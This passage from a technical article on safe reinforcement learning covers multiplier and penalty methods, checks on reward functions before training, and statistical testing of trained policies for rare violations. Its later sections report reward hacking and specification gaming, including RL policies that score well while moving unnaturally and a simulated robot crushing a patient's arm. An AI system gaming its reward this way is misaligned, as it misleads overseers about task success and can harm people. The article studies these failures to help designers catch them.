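The same mechanism would find the right mixture in the A/B example. Each trip with A raises the multiplier by 0.03η on average, and each trip with B lowers it by 0.02η. These changes cancel out when the agent uses A on 40 per cent of trips. If worn steering doubled A's violation rate to 10 per cent, the agent would come to use A on only 20 per cent of trips, keeping violations at 2 per cent without retraining. But the agent would adjust only after some extra violations, and only if B remained safe.

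*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also adjusts a multiplier during use, up to a maximum chosen for each environment. These maximums ranged from 1 to 30, so the method still needed some tuning.

Jiang and colleagues instead add the cost accumulated so far to the agent's state. A run that stays within the limit keeps its full reward, while a run that exceeds it loses λ times its total cost. Suppose a robot may spend 10 seconds per trip on loose paving. It can observe how much of this time remains, so it can take a short cut across the paving early on and avoid the paving later. A policy based only on the robot's position can't adjust the route to the time already used.

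They prove that the probability of exceeding the limit stays below α if

λ ≥ (R_free − R_safe) / (α × limit)

R_free is the best return without a constraint, and R_safe is the best return of any policy that never exceeds the limit. If R_free is 100, R_safe is 80, the limit is 10 and α is 5 per cent, then λ has to be at least 40. With normally distributed noise, there may be no policy that never exceeds the limit, in which case R_safe is undefined and the formula can't be used.

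Jiang and colleagues also show that, with a modified penalty, the best policy for any λ is also the best policy under a chance constraint with some α. The reverse doesn't hold, so a designer who starts with a particular α may find no λ that matches it. In the A/B example, the cost so far is zero until the violation happens, so observing it doesn't help the agent, and no λ produces the 2 per cent mixture.

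Carrying the count over from one trip to the next avoids this problem. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, keep a running total z of violations beyond the budget and give the agent

r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

where r is the ordinary reward and z′ is the total after the step. Φ is zero when there is no excess, grows with the square of a small excess, and grows in proportion to a large one. The agent therefore loses points when the excess grows and gets them back when it shrinks, and no single step can incur an unlimited penalty. An earlier method by Sootla and colleagues made the penalty infinite once the budget ran out.

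Yu and colleagues prove that both the total excess and the total loss of reward grow roughly as the square root of the number of steps, so after 100 times as many steps, the excess per step is about a tenth as large. The proof covers only tasks with a finite number of states and actions.

### Adaptive penalties on a walking robot

In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025) tested a simpler rule on a 60-kilogram four-legged robot. It earned reward for walking forward and lost some for tilting, with a limit of about 10 degrees. Their rule computes

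Δ = (sideways tilt/limit)² + (forward tilt/limit)²

and caps the result at 1. The reward for speed has a weight of 1 − Δ, and the tilt penalties share a weight of Δ. At half the limit in one direction, speed still has a weight of 0.75, but at the limit it counts for nothing.

In simulation, the robot exceeded the limit once in 50,000 training steps and reached 0.6 metres per second, as fast as a robot trained on speed alone. Over 25,000 steps, a robot trained with a carefully chosen fixed penalty exceeded the limit three times, and one trained with CRPO, a method that ignores the task reward whenever a limit is exceeded, never did. Both reached only about 0.3 metres per second. These violation counts are too small to show which of the three methods is safest, but the difference in speed is large.

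A standard multiplier method did worse than the fixed penalty, producing tilts of about 20 degrees. So a well-tuned penalty can be safer during training than a constraint whose multiplier reacts too slowly. But finding the right fixed penalty required a search, and each unsuitable value tried on a real robot could cause a fall.

The adaptive rule also worked on the physical robot, which completed five training trials of 300 episodes without falling. However, it did not prevent falls in a simulated one-legged hopper, where small errors have larger effects.

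### Should designers stop using fixed penalties?

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default in deep learning when a requirement is not negotiable. They say that there may be no penalty that leads to the constrained solution, and that finding a suitable one can take many training runs. They add that lowering a penalty can look like routine tuning, whereas relaxing a stated limit is a visible change that others can question.

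In a comparison of tuning, a classifier was trained to keep its average predicted probability for one class at or above 70 per cent. None of 20 penalty values, spread over six orders of magnitude, brought the average to within one percentage point of 70. The multiplier method did so with 15 of the same 20 values used as step sizes. It reached 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 74 per cent for the penalty that came closest to the target.

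Part of this difference comes from the spacing of the penalty grid. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might find a suitable penalty between 1 and 2.15. The experiment therefore supports the claim that multipliers are easier to tune in this task, but it doesn't show that penalties can't work.

Multipliers are also harder to adjust in reinforcement learning than in this classification task, because the algorithm has to estimate the violation rate from a limited number of noisy runs. If a policy commits violations on 2 per cent of trips and each update uses 100 trips, the estimated rate has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, so the multiplier will keep moving even when the policy's true violation rate is exactly at the limit. The sensitivity of PID control in the robot simulations suggests that the tuning advantage may not carry over to reinforcement learning.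 Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise stress that how well these methods work depends crucially on the multiplier.

The position paper acknowledges that penalties suit preferences the designer is willing to trade off, are simple to use, and often give adequate results. It also acknowledges that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, but argues that a penalty only moves the difficulty to choosing the penalty's size. In one of the paper's own examples, the multiplier method finds the solution only with extra damping.

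Ramirez and colleagues' argument is narrower than its title suggests, because they exempt classical penalty methods, which penalise only the amount by which a solution breaks a constraint. The squared penalty in the A/B example is one of these, but a penalty for every fall is not, since it also applies to falls that the budget allows.

### What a constraint leaves unsolved

Agents tend to use the violations that a budget permits. In five of the nine tasks that Belouadah and colleagues tested, their method finished with an average cost between 23.4 and 24.5, just under the limit of 25. An agent with a 2 per cent budget will accept a 2 per cent risk of a fall even to gain a hundredth of a point. With a penalty of 100 per fall, it would take that risk only for a gain of at least 2 points. A designer who dislikes every fall but also needs a firm limit can use a penalty and a constraint together.

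The designer can misplace the boundary of the cost region, just as with a penalty region. On the terrace, a 3 per cent budget for falls would allow the short route, even if the designer also wanted the robot to stay off the loose paving.

A policy that meets its constraint during training can also break it under different noise. In the target example, an agent trained with σ = 0.5 and a 1 per cent budget aims 0.16 left of centre. If σ rises to 1 and the agent keeps the same aim, it lands beyond the edge on 12 per cent of attempts. Retraining lowers this rate to 1 per cent, but the agent then hits the target only 36 per cent of the time.

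If every route carries more than a 2 per cent risk, no policy can meet the budget and the multiplier keeps growing. Ramirez and colleagues regard this growth as a useful warning. A fixed penalty would still produce a policy, without showing that the requirement was impossible.

### Safety margins

A designer can allow for noise by keeping the agent's aim a fixed number of standard deviations away from the boundary. With normally distributed error, a margin of 2σ leaves a 2.3 per cent chance of crossing the boundary, and 3σ leaves 0.13 per cent. Unlike the margin a penalty produces, this one doesn't depend on how much reward the agent could gain by going closer.

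The table shows the effect of a 3σ margin in the target example. At σ = 0.25, the centre of the target is already 4σ from the edge, so the margin changes nothing.

| σ | Hits, aiming at the centre | Violations | Hits with the margin | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Over 99.9% | 0.003% | Over 99.9% | 0.003% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 2.3% | 84% | 0.13% |
| 1 | 68% | 16% | 16% | 0.13% |

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong included a margin of three standard deviations in their estimate of the robot's tilt to allow for random variation from exploration. The one violation in simulation did not recur when they reran the policy without exploration. The physical robot learned to take short steps and barely lift its feet, which kept it stable but may have been less efficient than a longer stride. They also note that enforcing limits so strictly can slow learning under extreme conditions.

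A margin depends on an accurate estimate of the noise. If the designer assumes σ = 0.5 and sets a 3σ margin, but the true σ is 1, the agent crosses the boundary on 6.7 per cent of attempts instead of 0.13 per cent. The shape of the noise distribution also matters. With Laplace noise, a 3σ margin based on the correct σ still leaves a 0.7 per cent chance of crossing, about five times as high as with normal noise.

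The margin also has to account for how often the agent is at risk. A robot that moves along an edge for 100 steps, with an independent error at each step, has a 13 per cent chance of crossing it at least once if the margin is 3σ. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent requires a margin of about 3.7σ.

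## How can a penalty be checked before training?

A designer can find many faults in a penalty by calculating the returns of a few imagined runs and comparing them with what people would want. Training an agent and watching it is less reliable, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). The agent may behave badly only because it learned poorly, or behave well in training despite a fault in the reward function. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C, but the reward function ranks A first, C second and B third. An agent that can reach A will go there, so the fault won't show until A is unavailable and the agent chooses C over B.

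### Comparing two runs

Knox and colleagues published their eight sanity checks as a preprint in 2021 and in a journal in 2023. One check, the preference check, compares two runs that people would easily rank. If nearly everyone thinks run A is worse than run B, A should have a lower return.

A study of reward functions for self-driving cars compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. It assumed that everyone would prefer the parked car. Of the ten papers it examined closely, published between 2017 and 2020, nine gave enough information to estimate both returns. Seven of those nine reward functions gave the crash the higher return.

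The table shows Knox and colleagues' estimates for four of the nine reward functions. CARLA is a driving simulator, CIRL learns partly by imitating human drivers, and LeTS-Drive steers through crowds. The remaining one is for crossing junctions where the view is blocked.

| Reward function | Crash halfway | Parked | Full trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
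| Blocked-view junctions (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(The preprint prints −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, but the reward function it describes gives −2,342, and only that value leads to its published result.)

The CARLA reward function gave 1 point per metre and subtracted 0.00002 points for a collision that wrecked the car, as much as the car earned by moving 0.02 millimetres. CIRL's penalties were much larger. A crash that left the car in the oncoming lane for a second subtracted 1,100 points, but by then the car had earned 18,000 for its speed.

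These reward functions still discourage crashes, because a car that crashes halfway loses the points for the rest of the trip. But they give the car no reason to stay parked. Even a car that is certain to crash halfway scores more by setting off, so the best policy is to drive no matter how bad the steering or the weather is.

### How much risk a penalty allows

The two reward functions that passed the preference check may still allow too much risk. To find out how much, Knox and colleagues calculate the indifference point, which is the failure probability q that satisfies

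G(safe) = (1 − q) · G(success) + q · G(failure)

Solving for q gives

q = [G(success) − G(safe)] / [G(success) − G(failure)]

On the terrace, the robot scores −20 for the short route, −25 for the inner route and −120 for a trip with a fall. The indifference point is therefore 5/100, or 5 per cent. A designer who would accept only one fall in 1,000 trips needs a penalty of 5,000 instead of 100.

This calculation doesn't involve the noise, so the designer can do it without knowing how well the robot steers. Afterwards, the noise determines which actions stay within the limit. At the pillar, where the robot aims 10 centimetres from the edge, the risk of a fall is below 5 per cent if σ is less than about 6.1 centimetres.

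For driving, Knox and colleagues convert the indifference point into kilometres per collision:

K = [(1 − q)/q + 0.5] · d

Here d is the length of a trip, (1 − q)/q is the number of successful trips per crash, and 0.5 stands for the half trip before the crash. Suppose a 10-kilometre trip is worth 100 points, staying parked 0 and a crash −400. Then q is 20 per cent, there are four successful trips per crash, and K is 45 kilometres. The car should drive if it crashes less often than once every 45 kilometres, and otherwise stay parked.

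The blocked-view reward function has an indifference point of 16.5 per cent on a 20-metre trip, or one crash every 0.11 kilometres. LeTS-Drive's is 3.8 per cent on a 40-metre trip, or one crash every 1.02 kilometres. Knox and colleagues compared these crash rates with police-reported collisions of US drivers aged 16 and 17, multiplying the drivers' risk by 37 to represent drunk driving. LeTS-Drive's reward function was the strictest of the nine they checked, but it would still favour driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk teenagers.

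The estimates are rough. One of the nine papers is about a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Knox and colleagues also had to assume many trip lengths and speeds, and they ignored discounting, which nearly all the papers used. In the blocked-view task, discounting raises the result from 0.11 to about 0.14 kilometres. Using that paper's 60-second time limit instead of its 20-second one lowers it to about 0.05, because a parked car then loses more points. Changes of this size don't affect the conclusion, because their estimate for drunk teenage drivers is about 2,000 kilometres per collision.

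A low figure also doesn't mean a trained car would crash that often, because the figure describes the worst driving that still beats parking, and a car that can drive better scores higher by doing so. In the 10-kilometre example, a crash scores 500 points less than a successful trip. If speeding gains 1 point per trip, it is worthwhile only if it adds less than a 1 in 500 risk of a crash, or one extra crash per 5,000 kilometres. A designer should therefore repeat the check for each risky manoeuvre, comparing it with the next safest option as well as with parking.

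### Setting the penalty from an acceptable risk

The calculation also works in reverse. If a successful trip is worth R points and parking is worth zero, the penalty that corresponds to one crash every K kilometres is

L = R · (K/d − 0.5)

For the 10-kilometre trip worth 100 points, a standard of one crash per million kilometres requires a penalty of about 10 million.

The designer still has to choose the standard. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every part of the reward in money, which also avoids arbitrary weights. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020. If that is the penalty for a fatal crash and a 10-kilometre trip is worth 20 dollars, driving is worthwhile as long as it causes less than one death per 5.8 million kilometres. Someone who finds that death rate too high can object to it directly, which is much harder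 with a penalty of 10 or 1,000 points.

A penalty of 10 million would stop a beginner from learning to drive, because it would do best to leave the car parked. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it as the car improves. They regard the reduction in the penalty as a temporary training aid. The true reward function keeps its full penalty throughout, and the car is learning from it by the end of training.

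In the example, a car that crashes once every 20 kilometres gains from driving only if the penalty is below 150. At one crash per 1,000 kilometres, the limit is 9,950. The penalty could therefore start at about 100 and rise a hundredfold by the time the car reaches that standard. Knox and colleagues did not test such a schedule and leave it to future research to show that it works. The last stages would probably be the hardest, since a car that meets the final standard has to drive a million kilometres, on average, to experience one crash. If the designer stops early, the car will have trained with too small a penalty.

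The same equation applies to a language model that can either answer a question or decline to. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L. Answering is worthwhile if the model's chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). A designer who wants answers only when that chance is above t should set the penalty to t/(1 − t), which is 1 for a threshold of 50 per cent, 3 for 75 per cent and 9 for 90 per cent. There is no execution noise here, because the model gives the answer it chose, but it is uncertain whether that answer is correct.

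### Scoring a reward function against a person's ranking

A preference check gives a yes or no for each pair of runs. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, combine many such comparisons into one score, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks pairs of runs, the designer calculates how the reward function ranks the same pairs, and the score measures the agreement:

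(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that have the same order under the reward function and in the person's ranking, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score is 1 for full agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

In their example, a successful drive scores 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. They add a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of a successful drive and a 10 per cent chance of a crash, which has an expected return of 4. The reward function therefore ranks the gamble above parking, but a person would probably rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. If the crash scored below −90, the gamble would be worth less than parking and the coefficient would rise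 to 1.

Without the gamble, the coefficient would already be 1, because the person and the reward function rank success, parking and crashing in the same order. A list of guaranteed outcomes can show that a penalty is missing or has the wrong sign, but whether the penalty is large enough depends on how people rank risks. For an agent whose actions are noisy, the list should include gambles with different probabilities of failure.

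The coefficient also gives every pair the same weight. A list of 12 runs has 66 pairs, so reversing one pair lowers the score only to 0.97, even if that pair determines whether the car drives in fog.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners in Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world where an agent has to find food and water and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Participants saw two reward functions at a time and tried to pick the one that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 runs. They chose the one that led to better-performing agents 65 per cent of the time without the coefficient and 93 per cent of the time with it. The "expert" ranking came from the task's performance measure, so it was more consistent than a real person's might be.

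*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which another 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them could see 15 pairs of runs, with the return of each run and the one an expert preferred. One group could also see the coefficient. Agents trained on that group's final reward functions landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other group's.

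The groups had only six and five people, though. The five-person group's average of 20 per cent has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is possible only if one person's reward function worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never did. If one more person in that group had done as well, its average would have doubled. The coefficient also didn't save much work, as participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

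Both studies used rankings of individual runs, not of gambles, so they do not show whether the coefficient helps people choose a penalty for a noisy agent.

### Repairing a penalty from preferences

Preferences can also correct a reward function automatically. The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the written reward function and adds a learned correction to it. In each round, the method trains a policy on the corrected reward function, and a person compares that policy's runs with those of a reference policy. The method therefore repairs a penalty during training rather than checking it beforehand.

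The correction has to fit the person's choices while changing the written reward function as little as possible. If that function already ranks a pair of runs correctly, the method keeps the correction close to zero for both. If it ranks them wrongly, the method lowers the score of the worse run instead of raising the score of the better one, which suits a reward function that is missing a penalty. On the terrace, if a person preferred the inner route to a drive across the loose paving, the method would subtract points for the paving.

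The method matched or outperformed every alternative in four simulated tasks, including traffic control and insulin dosing, and usually needed fewer comparisons. However, a program generated the preferences from the true reward function, and each result is an average over only three training runs. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward function eventually made the results worse.

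Execution noise creates a further difficulty. The experiments assume that the probability of preferring one run to another depends on the difference between their returns:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp[G(B) − G(A)])

Suppose the true penalty for a fall on the terrace is 2,000. A run on the short route without a fall scores −20 and a run on the inner route scores −25, so the person prefers the short run in 99 per cent of such comparisons. Nearly 98 per cent of short runs end without a fall, so most comparisons favour the short route, which the designer should reject.

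When one of the two runs includes a fall, the person almost always prefers the other. This would be true even if the penalty were only 20, since the chance of preferring the run with the fall would then be about 1 in 3 million. So no realistic number of these comparisons can distinguish a penalty of 20, which makes the short route best, from one of 2,000, which makes the inner route best. Asking the person to choose between the inner route and a 2.3 per cent risk of a fall would distinguish the two penalties with far fewer comparisons.

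A person might instead judge the decisions in a run and ignore luck, so a lucky run along the edge would count as bad. One of the paper's proofs assumes this, with preferences that depend on how much worse each choice was than the best one available. But the paper calls this a strong assumption for its own experiments and says it is unclear whether people would judge whole runs this way.

### Measuring the distance between reward functions

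If a designer already has a trusted reward function, a distance measure can show how far a new one differs from it. EPIC, a measure by Gleave and colleagues, ignores differences that never affect the best policy, such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number. It also ignores potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′, where Φ can be any function of the state. Over a whole run, these additions cancel out except for an amount that depends only on the starting state.

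EPIC first removes any shaping by replacing the reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen sample of transitions. The distance is √[(1 − ρ)/2], which ranges from 0 to 1.

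The adjustment does not use the probabilities of moving between states, because Gleave and colleagues wanted the distance to remain meaningful in a new environment. Execution noise can therefore affect the distance only by changing which transitions are in the sample, and that effect can be tiny.

The table compares a penalty of 5 with one of 100 in the target example with w = 1. In a one-step task like this, removing the shaping only subtracts a constant. The table gives the distance for a sample of noisy attempts aimed at the centre, and the expected reward an agent loses if it uses the best aim for a penalty of 100 when the true penalty is 5.

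| σ | EPIC distance | Expected reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.078 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | 0.078 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.079 | 0.27 |

The distance hardly changes, while the loss grows more than a thousandfold. Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss cannot exceed a certain multiple of the distance, but the multiple is large. If the sample instead contains equal numbers of hits, misses to the left and misses to the right, the distance is 0.074 and the limit on the loss is above 9 points at all three noise levels. That limit is too high to be useful here, because a hit and a penalised miss differ by only 6 points.

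*STARC* (2023) proves that no measure built like EPIC is sound, meaning that a small distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the range of possible returns. It proposes a family of distances that provide this guarantee. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* uses one of these distances and explains that computing it starts by replacing each reward function with a standard representative of all those that rank policies the same way. Whether two reward functions rank policies the same way depends on the transition function, and therefore on the noise.

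This kind of distance can change with the noise level. Suppose the terrace robot can choose only between its two routes, and the designer compares penalties of 100 and 300. With a σ of 10 centimetres, both penalties make the inner route better, so the distance is 0. With a σ of 5 centimetres, a penalty of 100 makes the short route better and a penalty of 300 makes the inner route better, so the rankings are opposite and the distance is 1. But the designer has to supply the noise level, and a distance calculated for the wrong σ could be completely misleading.

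Designers can calculate the distance between two reward functions exactly only in small environments. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that EPIC needs every transition, so designers have to rely on samples in larger tasks. Sampling is a particular problem for penalties, because a sample without any falls gives a distance of zero between a penalty of 100 and one of 10,000.

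### Tuning by trial and error

Most designers appear to use none of these checks. Knox and colleagues asked researchers how they had designed the reward functions in the ten papers their study focused on. All eight who described the process had trained an agent, watched it, and adjusted the weights or terms until it behaved well.

Knox and colleagues warn that this can fit the reward function to one learning algorithm and one length of training. In the cliff-walking task, for example, a penalty of 100 keeps the agent away from the edge if it trains using SARSA with 10 per cent exploration, but no penalty, however large, would do so with Q-learning.

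The length of training matters for a similar reason. Designers usually tune the penalty in short training runs and then train the final agent for longer. The final agent is likely to be more skilled, so it can take routes that were too risky for the agents in the tuning runs. A penalty that kept those agents off the routes may be too small to keep the final agent off them.

Muslimani and colleagues cite *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, a 2023 study of this practice by Booth and colleagues. It found that practitioners struggled to set as few as four weights in Hungry-Thirsty, and it identified two dangers, overfitting and invalid task specifications. An invalid specification can result when designers score each state by how good it seems in isolation. For instance, if an agent earns points whenever it isn't thirsty, it may do best to stay by the water and never eat.

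Newer systems automate the trial and error. A language model writes several reward functions, a program trains an agent on each, and the model revises the most successful one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods and tests 30 design choices, of which only four clearly helped. One method, CARD, saves training time by first checking whether a new reward function scores earlier successful runs higher than failed ones. Like any check on individual runs, this preference check cannot show whether a penalty is large enough for a noisy agent.

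Policies with high scores in that study did not always behave well. In the walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward, and two of the paper's authors judged the movement unnatural in all nine. In another task, a simulated robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well while pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

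Comparing a gentle scratch with a crushing one would have revealed the missing penalty before training, but only if the designer had thought to make the comparison. Knox and colleagues therefore accept some trial and error. They consider it appropriate to change a reward function when an agent's behaviour reveals an outcome the designer had overlooked, such as the force on the patient's arm, but not just to help one algorithm learn.

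## How can a trained policy be tested against the intended one?

A reward function can pass every check before training and still lead to a bad policy, so a designer also has to test the policy itself. The designer first writes down the intended behaviour, then changes the noise, the penalty and the boundary one at a time, compares the learned policy with the exact optimal policy on a small version of the task, and runs enough trials to catch rare violations.

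### Stating the intended behaviour

The designer should state the claims about behaviour without using the reward function, because a score based on it would share its faults. The designer might require the delivery robot on the terrace to fall on fewer than 1 in 1,000 trips, stay off the loose paving on at least 99 per cent, and deliver within 30 seconds on at least 95 per cent. A parked robot would meet the first two requirements but fail the third.

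*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tests policies from the position of a buyer who can't see how the seller trained them. A run fails if the agent misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget. One policy for a simulated car missed the goal in 1.6 per cent of runs and exceeded the budget in 3.0 per cent. It would have passed a 5 per cent limit on either measure alone. But counting both, 4.6 per cent of runs failed, and the upper confidence bound on that rate was 5.1 per cent, so the test rejected the policy.

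A weighted score is a less strict test. In the test worlds of Leike and colleagues, the hidden score combines safety with progress on the task, so an agent that does nothing can score lower than one that finishes the task unsafely. That ranking may be sensible, but a designer with a firm limit on violations has to check that limit separately.

### Changing one thing at a time

In a realistic task, the designer rarely knows exactly how far from a hazard the agent should stay, but can often predict how that distance should change when the task changes. Software testers call checking such predictions metamorphic testing. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing policies, points out that a correct policy must pass these tests, but a faulty one may pass them too.

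In the example of the car passing a parked van, the steering error is 5 centimetres and the collision penalty is 100. The table shows what should happen after each change.

| Change | Clearance from the van | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 cm | 1 in 7,800 passes |
| Steering error of 10 cm, same policy | 18 cm | 1 in 30 |
| Steering error of 10 cm, retrained | 35 cm | 1 in 3,700 |
| Penalty of 1,000, retrained | 21 cm | 1 in 89,000 |
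| Penalty starts 10 cm before the van, retrained | 28 cm | Under 1 in 100 million |

Running the same policy under different noise tests the policy, whereas retraining it tests the reward function and the learning method. If a car retrained with a tenfold penalty keeps the same clearance and still has collisions, the training software may be clipping the reward, or the car may have had too few collisions to learn from. If the penalty region grows by 10 centimetres and the retrained car's path barely moves, the car probably hasn't learned where the penalty starts. In a task with only a few routes, though, a small change in the penalty may rightly have no effect, because it may not be enough to make another route better.

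The designer should test the policy with less noise as well as more, because a more precise robot may take a riskier route. On the terrace, a penalty of 250 keeps the robot on the inner route only until its steering error drops below about 4.9 centimetres. It then takes the short route and falls on almost 2 per cent of trips.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* includes a sweep of eight fixed penalty multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000. Among those that did not clearly lower the return, the experimenters chose the one with the fewest violations. In a driving task, no multiplier met that condition, so they used 0.3, which came closest. This rule puts the return ahead of reducing violations, so it may leave too many of them. A designer with a fixed limit on violations could instead discard every multiplier whose trained policy exceeds the limit, then choose the remaining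 one with the highest task success.

Changing one setting at a time can miss interactions between settings. On the cliff grid of Massiani and colleagues, for instance, a penalty that is large enough at one temperature may be too small at a higher one.

### Comparing the learned policy with the exact best one

Jueng's grid was small enough to solve exactly, so the learned policy could be compared with the best one. For a larger task, the designer can make a version with a few hundred states, solve it exactly, train an agent on it under the same noise, and check both policies against the requirements.

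| Exact best policy | Learned policy | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Meets them | Meets them | The reward function and the learning both work in this version |
| Meets them | Breaks them | The agent has not learned well enough |
| Breaks them | Breaks them | The reward function is wrong, and more training won't fix it |
| Breaks them | Meets them | The reward function is wrong, but the agent hasn't found its best policy |

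The last case is the easiest to overlook because the agent behaves well. In Russell and Norvig's grid, with the usual reward of −0.04 per move, the best policy ends in the −1 square on 1.4 per cent of runs. If the designer allows only 1 per cent, an agent that pushes against the wall instead of going up would pass, but only because it hasn't learned that going up scores slightly more. Further training could make it fail. If the penalty for the square is 2 instead of 1, the best policy never enters it, so an agent that does enter it has not learned that policy.

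Shrinking a task can change its best policy. Suppose an edge path saves 2 points over a detour but has ten exposed steps, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of a slip. The detour is best only if the penalty is above 101. If a smaller version has five exposed steps but the same saving, the penalty must be above 201. The designer should therefore halve the saving as well, which brings the threshold back to about 100.

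### How many clean runs are enough?

If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent runs is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

If a policy commits a violation on a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3. So after n clean runs, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that the violation rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the terrace robot falls on fewer than 1 in 1,000 trips takes about 3,000 trips without a fall, and showing that it falls on fewer than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If the robot falls once during the longer test, the test needs about 47,000 trips in total, and if it falls twice, about 63,000.

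GS and colleagues calculate that 45 runs without a failure are enough to meet a looser standard, a failure rate below 5 per cent at 90 per cent confidence. The test needs 77 runs if one fails and 306 if ten fail.

Testing under several conditions takes more runs, because each extra test gives a bad policy another chance to pass by luck. GS and colleagues tested nine combinations of noise and divided the allowed error among them. For a 5 per cent limit on the violation rate, this raises the number of runs without a violation needed per combination from 45 to 88. Retraining until a policy passes creates the same problem. If ten policies each have a true violation rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one completes 30,000 runs without a violation is 40 per cent.

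Running one policy more times also gives little information about the next policy trained in the same way. GS and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes per setting but trained only one policy with each algorithm in each task. Even if a designer trains five policies and all of them pass, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the share of bad policies is 45 per cent.

Estimating a violation rate takes far more runs than showing that it is below a limit. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), measuring a probability of about 10^(−r) to within 10 per cent takes about 10^(r+2) samples, or a million for a rate of 1 in 10,000. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a policy for a four-legged robot that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. At that rate, observing 100 failures would take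 about 280,000 runs, and 50 trials on a real robot would have less than a 2 per cent chance of producing a failure.

### Making failures more common

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed to estimate a failure rate by testing under conditions where failures are common, then correcting for how those conditions differ from normal use. Each failure gets a weight of p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability density of the conditions x in normal use and q(x) is their density in the test. The sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs estimates the failure rate in normal use.

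In the car and van example, an engineer could keep the policy but simulate a steering error of 10 centimetres instead of 5. About 1 pass in 30 then ends in a collision. An error just large enough to reach the van is 75 times as common in the test as in normal use, so a collision caused by that error counts as one seventy-fifth. Estimating the collision rate with a standard error of 10 per cent takes about 6,000 simulated passes this way, compared with about 780,000 at the normal noise level.

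For more complicated tasks, the engineer may not know which conditions cause failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions, such as the shape of a racetrack. The final agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used data from earlier in its training, when it failed more often. To find a failure, they sampled many starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

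In a driving simulator, random testing needed a median of 1,000 runs to find a crash, while guided search needed 5. A simulated humanoid fell about once in 110,000 random runs, but guided search found a fall in 33. The humanoid had trained for fewer than 300,000 runs, so random testing for the same number of runs could easily have found no falls.

Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor for importance sampling. This cut the number of runs needed from 510,000 to 15,000 when estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95 per cent confidence. The improvement is smaller than for finding a failure because a good estimate has to cover every common way of failing, whereas a search can stop at the first failure.

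### How these methods can mislead

The guided search works only if the weaker agents failed in similar ways to the final one. Uesato and colleagues also tried restarting the agent from situations where it had failed during training. This was often much faster than random testing, but it found no failures for one humanoid agent that could still fail from other starting positions.

Importance sampling can give a falsely low estimate if the test rarely includes some of the conditions that cause failures. Suppose the terrace is windy on 1 per cent of trips, and the robot falls on 1 per cent of those. Its designer doesn't know that a software fault also makes it fall on 1 in 1,000 calm trips, which brings the total to about 11 falls in 10,000 trips. The designer runs 990 windy trips and 10 calm ones. There is a 99 per cent chance that no calm trip ends in a fall, in which case the weighted estimate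 is about 1 in 10,000. If one does, that fall gets a weight of 99, and the estimate jumps to about 10 per cent.

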